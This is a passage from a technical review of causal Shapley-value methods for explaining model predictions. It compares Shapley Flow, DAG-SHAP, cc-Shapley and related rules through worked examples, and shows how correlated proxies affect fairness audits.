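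The algorithm finds the groups by starting with the coalition of all features and removing one feature at a time, choosing only features in the current group's smallest coalition. This reaches every group without listing all $2^n$ coalitions. The running time is proportional to the number of groups, which depends on the graph. In a chain of 20 features where only the last affects $Y$ directly, the 1,048,576 coalitions form 21 groups. If every feature has its own arrow into $Y$, each coalition is its own group, so the algorithm saves nothing.

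This limits its use for explaining predictions. A model that uses all its features has an arrow from each of them to the output, so no two coalitions merge. The saving therefore applies mostly to explanations of real outcomes or of models that ignore many of their inputs.

When there are too many groups, the algorithm evaluates as many as the user's computing resources allow, and each evaluation covers a new group. The researchers tested this on graphs from a large collection of tabular datasets. Across 156 datasets, the number of groups was often far below $2^n$. With the same number of evaluations, the new estimators had smaller errors than two leading general-purpose ones. Once the evaluations covered every group, the error fell to computer rounding error, while the general-purpose estimators still had noticeable errors after twice as many evaluations.

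"Exact" here means exact for a given structural model. None of these datasets came with a known causal graph, so the researchers learned a graph and its equations from each dataset and treated them as the truth. The experiment shows that the algorithm divides up $v$ accurately, but it doesn't show that $v$ reflects the real causal relationships.

### A benchmark with up to 1,000 features

Heskes and colleagues demonstrated their method on seven features. Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Integrated Gradients*, tested causal Shapley values on 100 to 1,000 features and compared them with a much faster alternative.

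Their method builds on integrated gradients, which moves from a baseline input to the actual input along a straight line and records how much each feature changes the output on the way. The causal version lets features move their effects along the path. Let $z_i(t)$ be the value of feature $i$ at point $t$ of the path, let $m_i$ be a prediction of that value from the feature's direct causes, and let $r_i=z_i-m_i$ be the remainder. Feature $i$ then receives

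$$\int_0^1 r_i'(t)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_i}\,dt\;+\;\sum_{j}\int_0^1 z_i'(t)\,\frac{\partial m_j}{\partial z_i}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_j}\,dt$$

The first integral is the direct effect, which counts only the part of the feature's change that its causes don't explain. The sum over the features that $i$ affects is the indirect effect. The method needs a full causal graph without cycles, a model with gradients (which rules out random forests), and a second model that predicts each feature from its direct causes. It doesn't need to sample from conditional distributions.

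In the benchmark, Michiels and colleagues generated data from a known structural model and trained a Lasso regression on the data. They compared each method's ranking of the features with the ranking by true causal effect, defined as the change in the model's average output when an intervention moves a feature from its baseline to its actual value. For features with no causes of their own, causal integrated gradients matched the true ranking almost perfectly, and causal Shapley values did nearly as well. Conditional Shapley values and ordinary integrated gradients did considerably worse. Causal integrated gradients took minutes to explain 100 cases, while causal Shapley values took hours.

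The speed advantage is convincing, but the accuracy comparison is less so, because some of the Shapley methods' error comes from limited sampling. Michiels and colleagues gave these methods fewer samples as the number of features grew, to keep the running time manageable.

Features without causes also suit the new method, which tends to credit the start of a causal chain. Suppose both features in the earlier chain $X_1\to X_2$, with $f=x_2$, move from 0 to 1. The true effects are 0.9 for $X_1$ and 1 for $X_2$. Causal integrated gradients gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the same as asymmetric causal Shapley values. Ordinary causal Shapley values are 0.45 and 0.55, further from the true effect of $X_1$ but in the right order. Michiels and colleagues report that their method also did best when they included all features, so cases like this evidently didn't dominate the benchmark.

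Both causal methods used the true causal mechanisms, so the benchmark doesn't test how they perform when the mechanisms are estimated or the graph is wrong. In two further experiments with thousands of genes, Michiels and colleagues left out causal Shapley values because they would have taken too long to compute.

### Learning the graph from data

When no expert can supply a graph, a causal discovery algorithm can estimate one from the data. Some of these algorithms test which variables become independent once others are known, and remove the arrows between them. Others search for a graph that fits the data well with few arrows. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* uses the second kind for its 156 datasets. *Causal SHAP* (Ng et al., 2025) also uses causal discovery to account for dependence between features.

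Several graphs usually fit the data equally well, so the algorithm leaves some connections without a direction, and someone has to choose their directions before computing the values. For the 156 datasets, the researchers used a simple greedy procedure. This is reasonable for testing an algorithm's speed, but a poor basis for telling an applicant why a bank refused a loan.

In the example with age, income and debt, every pair remains correlated even when we know the third feature. No independence test can then rule out an arrow or determine its direction, so all six causal orders of the three features fit the data equally well. Income's share is 0 under some of these orders and as high as 0.35 under another. If we know from outside the data that neither income nor debt affects age, two orders remain. The data can't distinguish between them, and income's share is 0.25 under one and 0 under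 the other.

Search algorithms of this kind also commonly assume that no hidden variable affects two of the recorded ones. If one does, the algorithms may draw an arrow between two variables that are related only through a hidden common cause.

### When the graph is wrong

The same example shows how much different mistakes can change the shares. Suppose that age actually affects both income and debt, that income affects debt, and that the model's output is still debt.

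| Graph we assume | Age | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Income → debt missing, reversed or replaced by a hidden common cause | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Age → debt missing | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| Age → income missing | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Age → income reversed | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.58 |

A mistake about one arrow can also change the share of a feature at neither end of the arrow. For instance, removing the arrow from age to income raises debt's share from 0.55 to 0.60.

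Nobody seems to have systematically measured how errors in the causal graph affect causal Shapley values. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* lists this as a question for future work. The closest evidence comes from Michiels and colleagues, who removed, reversed and added arrows in the graph for causal integrated gradients. Removing or reversing arrows made the results worse, while adding false ones had almost no effect. Lee and colleagues' single-arrow tests of asymmetric Shapley values mostly showed small shifts.

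Extra arrows might also be harmless for causal Shapley values with equal weights. If debt doesn't depend on age once we know income, a model that predicts debt from both will learn to ignore age, provided it has enough data, so the added arrow has no effect. Extra arrows are not always harmless for asymmetric values, as the XOR example showed.

However, the argument fails when a hidden cause links the two features. If income and debt are correlated only because of parental wealth, adding an arrow from income to debt counts that correlation as causal and raises income's share from 0 to 0.25. Michiels and colleagues likewise found that hidden common causes distorted the size of their attributions. So including a doubtful arrow is the safer choice only if we are fairly confident that the features have no hidden common cause.

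## Crediting causal links, independent noise and causal context

Causal Shapley values set a whole feature, so its influence travels along all of its arrows in the causal graph. If we know the graph, we can divide the credit more finely, among single arrows or among the parts of each feature that its causes don't explain. We can also keep the features as players but set only features other than the one we are judging.

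We illustrate the differences with the earlier linear model $f=x_1+2x_2$ of a gene $x_1$ and disease state $x_2$. Disease state follows $X_2=0.5X_1+N_2$, where the noise $N_2$ stands for everything else that affects it. We compare a patient whose features are both 1, so $N_2=0.5$, with a reference patient whose features and noise are all 0. The output is 3 for the first patient and 0 for the reference patient.

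### Shapley Flow

*Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2020) divides this rise among the graph's arrows. The user supplies the graph, an equation for each variable, the case to explain and one or more reference cases.

Every arrow starts with the reference value of the variable it leaves. The algorithm picks a variable with no causes, follows one of its arrows, updates the variable at the other end, and continues until it reaches the output. It credits the change in the output to every arrow on that route. It then returns to the last fork and takes the next route, repeating this until it has taken every route. Each arrow's final credit is its average over all the orders in which such a search could follow the arrows.

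Our example has three routes:

| Route | Change in the output |
|---|---|
| gene → output | 1 |
| gene → disease state → output | 1 |
| noise → disease state → output | 1 |

The arrow from disease state to the output lies on two routes, so it gets 2. The credits on the arrows entering the output are 1 from the gene and 2 from disease state, which are the marginal shares. The credits on the arrows leaving the gene and the noise total 2 and 1, which are the asymmetric shares. A single diagram therefore shows both the direct and the upstream attribution, and the credit entering disease state equals the credit leaving it.

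For any line that separates the starting variables from the output, the credits of the arrows crossing it add up to 3, and an arrow that crosses two such lines has the same credit for both. Wang and colleagues prove that their method is the only one with these two properties that is also linear and gives nothing to arrows that never change the output. The second property, equal credit across lines, is why the method finishes each route before starting another. If we treat everything past the line as a black box, a change that enters the box reaches the output at once, so the more detailed graph must behave the same way.

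In a test with linear models, Shapley Flow reproduced without error both each feature's direct effect and the total change in the output after an intervention on that feature. Marginal values matched only the direct effects, and conditional and asymmetric values matched neither. But a method that gives one number per feature can't match two different targets, so the test mainly confirms that Shapley Flow calculates these effects correctly.

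One model uses 18 measurements from a health survey of 9,932 people to predict survival, and a higher output means a higher risk of death. For a 40-year-old compared with a 35-year-old, age received +0.10 under the marginal rule and +0.16 under the asymmetric one, but −0.26 under the conditional rule, as if being older lowered the risk. This person's blood magnesium level suggested an age above 40, so when magnesium entered before age, adding the real age lowered the expected risk. Shapley Flow instead showed age raising the risk both directly and through blood pressure.

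The method needs a complete graph, and Wang and colleagues leave open whether it can work with a partial one. They drew the survey's graph themselves and call it an oversimplification. Adding up the credit on a feature's outgoing arrows gives its total importance, but we can't add these totals across features. In our example, the gene and disease state would each get 2, for a sum of 4, but the output rises by only 3.

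### Intervening on one arrow at a time

*Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* proposes DAG-SHAP, which also treats the causal graph's arrows as the players but gives feature shares that add up. The paper finds a different fault in each earlier causal variant.

With equal weights on all orderings, causal Shapley values sometimes set disease state before the gene. Disease state then gets credit for its whole value, including the half that came from the gene, and in our example both features get 1.5. Asymmetric values avoid this by always putting the gene first. But if the two features interact, the gene then gets no credit for the effect of combining it with the patient's actual disease state.

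DAG-SHAP fixes the value that a single arrow carries and leaves the other arrows alone. For an arrow $e$, the credit is

$$\Psi(e)=\frac{1}{|\Pi|}\sum_{\pi\in\Pi}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid do(P_e^{\pi}\cup\{e\})\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid do(P_e^{\pi})\big]\Big)$$

Here $P_e^{\pi}$ contains the arrows ahead of $e$ in the ordering $\pi$, and $do(T)$ makes every arrow in $T$ carry the actual value from the case we are explaining. The set $\Pi$ contains the orderings in which all the arrows into each feature come before any arrow out of it. A feature's share is the sum of the credits for its outgoing arrows.

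We can show an interaction by changing the model to $f=x_1x_2$, whose output rises from 0 to 1. The arrow from the gene to disease state must come before the arrow from disease state to the output, which leaves three orderings. We keep the noise at its reference value of 0 until the last of these arrows sets disease state to 1.

| Order of the arrows | gene → disease state | gene → output | disease state → output |
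|---|---|---|---|
| gene → disease state, gene → output, disease state → output | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| gene → disease state, disease state → output, gene → output | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| gene → output, gene → disease state, disease state → output | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

The gene gets 0.67 and disease state gets 0.33. The paper obtains the same shares in a similar example with a product. (Its main worked example, where the output is the larger of two features, lists an average of 5/4 that should be 1 with the stated baseline.)

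For our two models, the methods compare as follows, with the gene's share first:

| Method | $f=x_1+2x_2$ | $f=x_1x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | (1, 2) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Causal, equal weights | (1.5, 1.5) | (0.75, 0.25) |
| Asymmetric causal | (2, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Shapley Flow, arrows into the output | (1, 2) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Shapley Flow, arrows out of the gene and the noise | (2, 1) | (0.75, 0.25) |
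| DAG-SHAP | (2, 1) | (0.67, 0.33) |

For the linear model, DAG-SHAP gives the same answer as asymmetric causal values. The two differ only when features interact, and then the choice between 0.5, 0.67 and 0.75 for the gene is a convention about how to split a joint effect. The extra cooperation also relies on mixed inputs that can be unrealistic. In the third ordering, the model first receives the patient's gene together with a disease state generated from the reference gene. Asymmetric causal values don't need such mixtures when the whole graph is known.

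The paper's criticism of Shapley Flow is weaker. It claims that the method can't credit what a feature contributes on its own, because only variables with no incoming arrows introduce new credit. This is true if we draw the graph without noise variables. But Wang and colleagues attached a noise variable to each feature in their health survey, and in our example the arrow from the noise variable carries exactly the credit that the paper says is missing.

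The experiments compare DAG-SHAP with four other methods on a synthetic dataset, census income data and data on young men's wages. The average absolute errors with neural networks were:

| Method | Synthetic | Census | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAG-SHAP | 6.84 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Marginal | 19.80 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Conditional | 31.02 | 0.61 | 2.44 |
| Causal, equal weights | 58.75 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
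| Asymmetric | 78.92 | 0.63 | 1.76 |

These errors are distances from a benchmark that favors DAG-SHAP by construction. To get the "correct" shares, the researchers split each feature with several outgoing arrows into copies with one arrow each, calculated asymmetric causal values for the copies, and added them up. Setting a copy is then the same as fixing its arrow. In our example, the split graph has three players and the same three orderings as the table above, so the benchmark would be identical to DAG-SHAP. The errors therefore show how far the other methods are from DAG-SHAP, but not which method is right. The experiments also leave out Shapley Flow, DAG-SHAP's closest competitor.

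The paper reports that explaining one case took 57.5 seconds on a graph with 100 features and 200 arrows, using 128 orderings and 128 parallel threads. The printed algorithm draws random orders of all the arrows and discards any order that is not permitted. Only about one order in $7\times10^{23}$ is permitted in that graph, so the software presumably builds permitted orders directly.

### Credit for a variable's own noise

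Suppose train A is late, train B waits for it, and train C then waits for B. If we measure how much of C's delay is due to B with a do-intervention that makes B punctual, we count the delay B inherited from A as well as any delay B added. Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions*, want to count only the delay B added.

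They start from a structural model and substitute the equations into one another until the target $Y$ depends only on the noise terms, $Y=F(N_1,\dots,N_n)$. These noise terms are the players. The value of a coalition is minus the uncertainty about $Y$ that remains once we know the noise terms in it. If we measure uncertainty by variance, this is

$$v(S)=-\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid N_S)\big]$$

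The ordinary Shapley formula then divides the total variance of $Y$ among the variables. The result describes how the target varies across a population, so it can't explain why one patient has a high score.

In the chain $X_1\to X_2\to Y$, suppose $X_1=N_1$, $X_2=X_1+N_2$ and $Y=X_2$. If $N_1$ has variance 1 and $N_2$ has variance 0.25, $Y$ has variance 1.25. Learning $N_1$ reduces this variance by 1 and learning $N_2$ reduces it by 0.25, in either order, so the share of $X_1$ is 1 and the share of $X_2$ is 0.25. As the variance of $N_2$ shrinks to zero, $X_2$ becomes an exact copy of $X_1$ and the share of $X_2$ falls smoothly to zero.

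Causal Shapley values, by contrast, give credit to a copy. If $X_2$ is an exact copy of $X_1$ and we measure how much variance disappears when we set a feature, setting either one removes all of it. Each therefore gets 0.5, although $X_2$ introduces no variation of its own. Asymmetric values would also give the copy nothing, but only because they fix the order. The noise terms are independent and can enter in any order, so adding an arrow of strength zero changes nothing and the jump in the XOR example doesn't occur.

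We usually can't observe or control the noise, so Janzing and colleagues describe an equivalent intervention on the variable itself. For train B, we would look at the delay it inherited, draw a new extra delay from the usual distribution, and delay B by the two combined. This keeps B's normal dependence on A, whereas a do-intervention would cut it.

But the answer depends on equations that the data may not determine. Let $X$ and $Y$ be independent fair coin flips. In one structural model, $Y$ is pure noise, so $X$ contributes nothing. In another, $Y$ is the XOR of $X$ and a hidden fair coin, so $X$ contributes half of $Y$'s one bit of uncertainty. Both models have the same graph and produce the same data.

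Janzing and colleagues defend this with the example of an encrypted message. Without the key, the encrypted text looks unrelated to the original, even though it was produced from the original. This example is a good reason to want a measure that distinguishes the two models, but it doesn't help someone who has only the data. In practice, people often assume that noise is additive, so that $N_j$ is the difference between $X_j$ and its average given its causes. Shapley Flow relies on a similar choice whenever it includes noise variables.

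The split of credit also depends on which variables we record. If we leave $X_1$ out of the copy example, all the variation seems to start at $X_2$, which then gets all the credit. Adding another exact copy between $X_2$ and $Y$ doesn't change the existing shares.

### Associations created by a common effect

The methods so far are designed for a target that the features influence. In medicine, the target often causes the features, such as symptoms or test results. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) shows how conditional values can then credit a feature unrelated to the target.

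They imagine a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. Blood glucose $G$ depends on the carbohydrates eaten, $C$ (in grams), and on whether the patient has diabetes ($Y=1$) or not ($Y=0$):

$$G=85+0.4\,C+40\,Y+U$$

Diabetes has a probability of 0.15, $C$ is normal with mean 60 and standard deviation 25, and the noise $U$ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. Breakfast and diabetes are independent. But glucose is a common effect of the two, called a collider, and once we know its value, they become dependent. A large breakfast explains a high reading, so diabetes becomes less likely. Working through the probabilities gives

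$$P(Y=1\mid G,C)\approx\sigma\big(0.4\,(G-0.4\,C-109)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. Consider two patients with the same glucose reading of 137, one after a breakfast with 100 grams of carbohydrates and the other after 20:

| | 100 g breakfast | 20 g breakfast |
|---|---|---|
| Risk given breakfast only | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Risk given glucose only | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Risk given both | 0.01 | 1.00 |
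| Conditional shares (breakfast, glucose) | (−0.23, +0.09) | (+0.27, +0.58) |
| Asymmetric shares | (0, −0.14) | (0, +0.85) |
| cc-Shapley shares | (0, +0.09) | (0, +0.58) |

The conditional share of the large breakfast is −0.23, which someone could easily misread as evidence that carbohydrates protect against diabetes.

The "cc" in cc-Shapley stands for causal context. The method observes the feature it is judging but sets the features that form its context. In place of $v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)$, it uses

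$$I_{do(S)}(X_j)=\mathbb{E}\big[Y\mid X_j,\,do(S)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[Y\mid do(S)\big]$$

and averages this over coalitions with the usual Shapley weights. If someone set the patient's glucose to 137, for instance with a drip, the reading would no longer be evidence about diabetes or breakfast. Learning about breakfast would then leave the risk at 0.15, so its share is zero. When we judge glucose, we set breakfast and observe the reading, which still tells us about diabetes. More generally, a feature gets zero if the graph gives it no association with the target, because setting other features can't create one.

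Martin and Haufe explain why they don't also set the value of the feature being judged. Neither glucose nor breakfast causes diabetes, so do-Shapley values and intrinsic causal contributions are zero for both. Causal Shapley values explain the model's prediction rather than the disease, and they again give a large breakfast a negative share.

That negative share correctly describes the model, which needs information about the breakfast to predict risk from the reading. A doctor who ignored the breakfast would put the first patient's risk at 0.47 instead of 0.01. So the zero from cc-Shapley makes sense if we ask which features are related to diabetes, but not which facts are needed for the prediction.

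The formula also treats the judged feature differently from the others, so the shares don't come from a single value function $v$ and efficiency fails. The first patient's risk is 0.14 below average, but the cc-Shapley shares add up to +0.09. Asymmetric shares also give breakfast nothing in this example, and they do add up to the difference from average. Martin and Haufe object that asymmetric values treat causal chains inconsistently. $X$ gets credit when it affects $Y$ through $M$, but none when $Y$ affects $X$ through $M$, because $M$ then enters first.

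Scoring each feature on its own would also avoid the problem, but it would miss features that matter only in combination. Martin and Haufe illustrate this with the product of two fair binary variables, claiming that neither is informative alone. This is wrong because learning one of them moves the expected product from 1/4 to either 0 or 1/2. Their point does hold for the XOR function, where learning one variable leaves the expected output at 1/2.

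They tested the idea on 3,000 random linear models with eight features and looked at how one feature's coefficient changed when they added a second feature as context. If the second feature was mainly a common effect, observing it usually changed the coefficient a lot, while setting it left the coefficient almost unchanged. They recovered the graphs from the data with an algorithm for linear models with non-Gaussian noise, which these models had.

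In a second simulation, body mass index (BMI) raises the risk of diabetes, and both affect two blood sugar measurements. Conditional Shapley values made a high BMI look protective. The cc-Shapley values had the right sign, because setting the blood measurements changes neither BMI nor diabetes.

The real data were measurements of eight proteins in cells, with a published causal graph. The task was to predict the level of one protein, PKA, from the other seven. Another protein, PKC, had a slightly positive association with PKA on its own. Its conditional Shapley values were mixed or negative, while its cc-Shapley values stayed slightly positive. This fits the collider explanation, because the two proteins have several common effects, but nobody knows the correct attributions. Martin and Haufe also calculated the values from a simulation fitted to the data and the graph, so errors in either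 would carry over to the values.

The method requires the causal graph and assumes no hidden common causes. It also requires fitting two models for every combination of a feature and a context, and Martin and Haufe have not yet tested faster approximations.

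## How each variant treats correlated proxies

A lender can delete sex from its model and still keep features such as occupation and working hours, which help to predict it. Features like these are proxies. They carry information about another variable because the two are dependent. If we ask whether the lender's model relies on sex, we could mean three different things:

- Which inputs does the model use? Would the output change if we typed in a different sex and left everything else alone?
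- What information does the model exploit? Does knowing someone's sex help us guess the output?
- What drives the prediction in the real world? Would the output be different if the person's sex had been different, along with everything that sex influences?

For a feature that is unrelated to the others, the answers usually agree. For proxies, they can be completely different.

### Three models that agree on all real data

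Suppose $x_1$ causes $x_2$, which is always an exact copy of $x_1$. Both have mean 0, and we want to explain an output of 1 at $(1,1)$. The three models below give the same output for every input that can occur. We calculated the shares ourselves and list the share for $x_1$ first in each pair.

| Rule | $f=x_1$ | $f=x_2$ | $f=3x_1-2x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (3, −2) |
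| Conditional | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Asymmetric conditional, $x_1$ first | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Causal, equal weights | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (2, −1) |
| Causal, if a hidden cause produces both features | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (3, −2) |

The marginal shares equal the model's weights, so an engineer can see from them exactly which inputs the model uses. They don't show that all three models make the same prediction for any given real person. A developer who wants $x_1$ to look irrelevant can therefore deploy the second model.

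The conditional shares show that either feature is enough to predict the output. They are the same for all three models, so nobody can hide a dependence by rewriting the formula. But they don't show which feature the formula contains or which feature is the cause.

The asymmetric Shapley values give all the credit to $x_1$, where the information came from. They don't show whether the model uses $x_1$ at all, and putting $x_2$ first in the ordering would reverse the shares.

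The causal shares are harder to interpret. If the model is $f=ax_1+bx_2$ with $a+b=1$, setting $x_1$ to 1 also sets $x_2$ to 1, so $v(\{1\})=1$. Setting $x_2$ to 1 leaves $x_1$ at its average of 0, so $v(\{2\})=b$. The shares are therefore $1-b/2$ and $b/2$. Setting $x_1$ alone raises the average output by 1 in all three models, yet its share is 1, 0.5 or 2, because the share also counts what $x_1$ adds when $x_2$ is already set, which depends on the model's formula. A better measure of the total effect of $x_1$ is $v(\{1\})-v(\emptyset)$.

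The last row uses the same data and models as before, but neither feature influences the other. The causal shares then equal the marginal ones, as they did for the hidden common cause in the four-graph comparison.

### The census model that stopped using sex

In their paper on the data manifold, Frye and colleagues tested this on census records of about 49,000 people. They trained a neural network on 13 features, including sex, to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, and it was right for 85% of the test cases. They then produced a second version that no longer used sex directly. It was just as accurate and matched the original's predictions on more than 98.5% of the data.

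The marginal rule gave sex a global value of zero for the second version. The conditional rule produced similar explanations for the two versions, although the paper shows this in a bar chart and doesn't report a number for sex alone.

The marginal value is zero because changing the entry for sex no longer changes the output. The conditional value reflects the predictions that men and women receive, which hardly changed. When sex enters first, its contribution is the average prediction for people of that sex minus the average for everyone. Two models with the same outputs have the same gap between men and women, even if their formulas differ.

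This doesn't prove that sex caused anyone's prediction. Another developer might have no data on sex and use working hours because they predict income. If their model gave the same outputs, it would have the same conditional values, so we can't tell from these values whether a developer included working hours as a substitute for sex.

The reason for the correlation matters too. Sex may influence working hours, for instance through who looks after the children, but the same correlation could appear without any such influence if the survey missed men who work short hours. The conditional value shows that the predictions contain information about sex, but we need causal assumptions to explain how it got there.

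*Null importance* makes a similar distinction between definitions of fairness. Demographic parity requires predictions to be statistically independent of the protected attribute. Counterfactual fairness requires that intervening on the attribute would not change the distribution of predictions. The gap between men and women is evidence about demographic parity, but it is evidence about counterfactual fairness only if we know why the features are correlated.

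### A sensitive variable that nobody recorded

Datasets often omit the sensitive variable. A variable that isn't a player can't receive a share of the credit, so if a lender never recorded race, all the credit goes to recorded features such as postcode and school. A causal graph can include race as a hidden common cause, but this only changes how the rule divides credit among those features.

In one of the simulations in *Null importance*, hidden variables determine the outcome, and the recorded features are noisy readings of them. The features help predict the outcome, but changing any of them would not affect it. Like the barometer that predicts rain, these features would get credit under causal Shapley values but zero under do-Shapley values.

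The best remedy is to collect the missing variable for a sample of people. An auditor can then add it as a player under the conditional rule or in cohort Shapley, even though the model has no input for it.

If the auditor has to guess the variable, for example from surnames, the result will be less reliable. Suppose two groups are the same size and the guess is right for 90% of each. If the errors are unrelated to the predictions, the gap between the guessed groups will be 80% of the true gap. If people with high predictions are easier to misclassify, the error could be much larger and go in either direction.

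### Many proxies, small shares

A model can also spread its use of a sensitive variable over many weak proxies. Suppose the sensitive variable is age, measured in standard deviations from the mean. Each proxy is age plus independent noise with the same variance, and everything is normally distributed. The model outputs the average of the proxies and does not take age as an input. We explain an output of 1 for someone whose age and proxies all equal 1, and we add age as a player.

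| Number of proxies | Variance in predictions explained by age | Age, conditional | Each proxy, conditional | Age, causal | Age, asymmetric (age first) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 2 | 67% | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 5 | 83% | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 10 | 91% | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 1 |

As we add proxies, the noise averages out and the predictions follow age more closely. Yet age's conditional share falls from 0.50 to 0.20, because in most orderings several proxies enter before age and reveal most of it. An auditor who compared these shares could wrongly conclude that the ten-proxy model depends less on age.

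Age's share stays at 0.50 under the causal rule and at 1 under the asymmetric rule, but both rules require us to know that age causes the proxies. The marginal rule gives age nothing. If nobody recorded age, ten proxies get 0.1 each, and no single share looks alarming. This happens under the marginal and conditional rules, and also under the causal rule with a hidden common cause.

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, raise a related objection to the conditional rule. Take a model with two features, A and B, and add a feature C that is an exact copy of B. In the new game, A enters before both copies only a third of the time, so

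$$\phi_A=\tfrac13\,\big[v(A)-v(\emptyset)\big]+\tfrac23\,\big[v(AB)-v(B)\big]$$

Without C, both weights are one half. The copy adds no information, but it can still change A's share.

For example, let A and B have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.6. The model outputs their sum, and both equal 1, so the output is 2. If only one value is known, the expected output is 1.6.

| Rule | A | B | C |
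|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional, without C | 1.0 | 1.0 | – |
| Conditional, with C | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Asymmetric, B before C | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Asymmetric, A and B before C | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

Adding the copy, C, lowers B's share from 1.0 to 0.6, but raises the combined share of B and C to 1.2 and reduces A's share. If B is a sensitive feature and C is not, fairness audits with and without C would report different values for B, even though the model is effectively the same. The marginal rule avoids part of this problem because A's share stays at 1 as long as its weight in the model is unchanged. The split between B and C still depends on how training divided the weight between them.

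Asymmetric values solve the problem if C must come after both A and B, because adding C then leaves the values of A and B the same. Kumar and colleagues write that knowing B causes C is enough, which isn't quite right. If we only require B to come before C, the permitted orderings are A–B–C, B–A–C and B–C–A. B comes before A in two of the three, so adding C moves 0.2 from A to B, even though C gets nothing.

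### Treating correlated features as one player

Another way to avoid dilution is to give related features a single share. *groupShapley* (Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas, 2021) divides the features into groups and applies the ordinary Shapley formula with the groups as players. All the features in a group become known at once, and the value function is still the conditional one. The four Shapley properties hold for the groups. The method also takes much less computation, because 50 features in 5 groups need only 32 coalitions instead of about $10^{15}$.

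If we group B with C in the example above, the pair gets 1.0 and A gets 1.0, the same as without the copy. In the age example, grouping the proxies gives 0.5 to age and 0.5 to the group, however many proxies it contains.

A group's share does not generally equal the sum of its members' individual shares. Jullum and colleagues prove that the two are equal if the groups are independent and the model is a sum of functions, one for each group. In their simulations of linear models with ten normally distributed features, the difference grew as the correlations increased.

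They also report large differences for a non-linear model with interactions between groups, even when all the features were independent. This is puzzling because every interaction in the printed formula involves only two features. Both calculations split such an interaction the same way when features are independent, so there should be no true difference. Sampling error or a coding mistake might explain the result. Interactions between three features do produce a difference. If the model multiplies three independent features with mean 0, each gets a third of the output, so two of them get two thirds in total, but they get only half when grouped as a pair.

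Jullum and colleagues suggest grouping features either by meaning or by how strongly they depend on each other. They say there is no gold standard and that trying several groupings can be informative. For proxies, grouping by dependence seems the better choice, since it keeps together the features that dilute each other's credit. It still requires a cutoff, and a feature just outside the group will still share credit with the group.

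The main drawback of grouping features is that it can hide the one we care about. If we group $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the three-model table, the group gets 1 for every model, and we can no longer see that one model has weights of 3 and −2.

The paper's car insurance example has the same problem. The model predicts whether a customer will make a claim, and the features are grouped into personal information, track record and car information. For a single mother of four, personal information raised the predicted risk most. Jullum and colleagues find this unsurprising because she drives 27 miles to work and two of her children drive. But the group also contains gender, marital status and single parenthood, so we can't tell from its share which of these features mattered. Keeping gender separate and grouping its proxies would be safer for a fairness audit.

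### What a share of zero implies

A feature can get a Shapley value of zero because its contributions cancel, as the causal example with $f=x_2-0.45\,x_1$ showed. A value near zero therefore doesn't justify ignoring or deleting a feature, though people often treat it as if it does. The null player property guarantees only that a feature that contributes nothing to any coalition gets zero. *Null importance* gives no separate result for marginal or conditional values, but the same reasoning applies to them.

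| Rule | A feature must get zero if | A feature can still get zero when |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | the model never uses it | the model uses it, but its contributions cancel |
| Conditional | learning it never changes the expected output, whatever else we know | learning it does change the expected output, but the changes cancel |
| Asymmetric conditional | it adds nothing in any permitted ordering | it is the only input the model uses, as with $f=x_2$ above |
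| Causal | setting it never changes the average output, whatever else we set | setting it does change the average output, but the changes cancel |

Suppose the conditional rule is applied to $f=-2x_1+3x_2$, where the features have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. At $(1,1)$, $x_1$ adds 0.4 when it enters first and −0.4 when it enters second, so its share, the average of the two, is zero despite its weight of −2. A zero for one person is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores a feature. This problem may not be frequent, since *Null importance* notes that, as far as its authors know, nobody has shown such cancellation to be common with causal values.

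Under the marginal rule, averaging the absolute values over many people isn't enough to avoid cancellation. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) constructs a model that depends on a feature whose marginal value is zero for every point in the data.

A smaller example shows how unrealistic inputs can reduce the share of a feature the model uses to zero. Suppose two binary features always agree, with $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ equally common. The model outputs 0 at $(0,0)$, 1 at $(1,1)$, 5 at $(1,0)$ and 6 at $(0,1)$. At $(1,1)$, $x_1$ adds 2.5 when it enters first and −2.5 when it enters second. The same happens at $(0,0)$, so $x_1$ gets a share of zero at both inputs that occur, even though changing it alone always changes the output.

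Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that the marginal value identifies unused features if we check enough points. A feature's value is zero at every combination of individually possible feature values, including combinations that never occur together, if and only if the model ignores the feature on all those combinations. In our example, the value of $x_1$ at $(1,0)$ is 2.5, which shows that the model uses $x_1$. They recommend shuffling each column of the data separately before computing the values. They also prove that if a feature's average value on the shuffled data is small, removing the feature has little effect on the model's output on that data, even with the KernelSHAP approximation.

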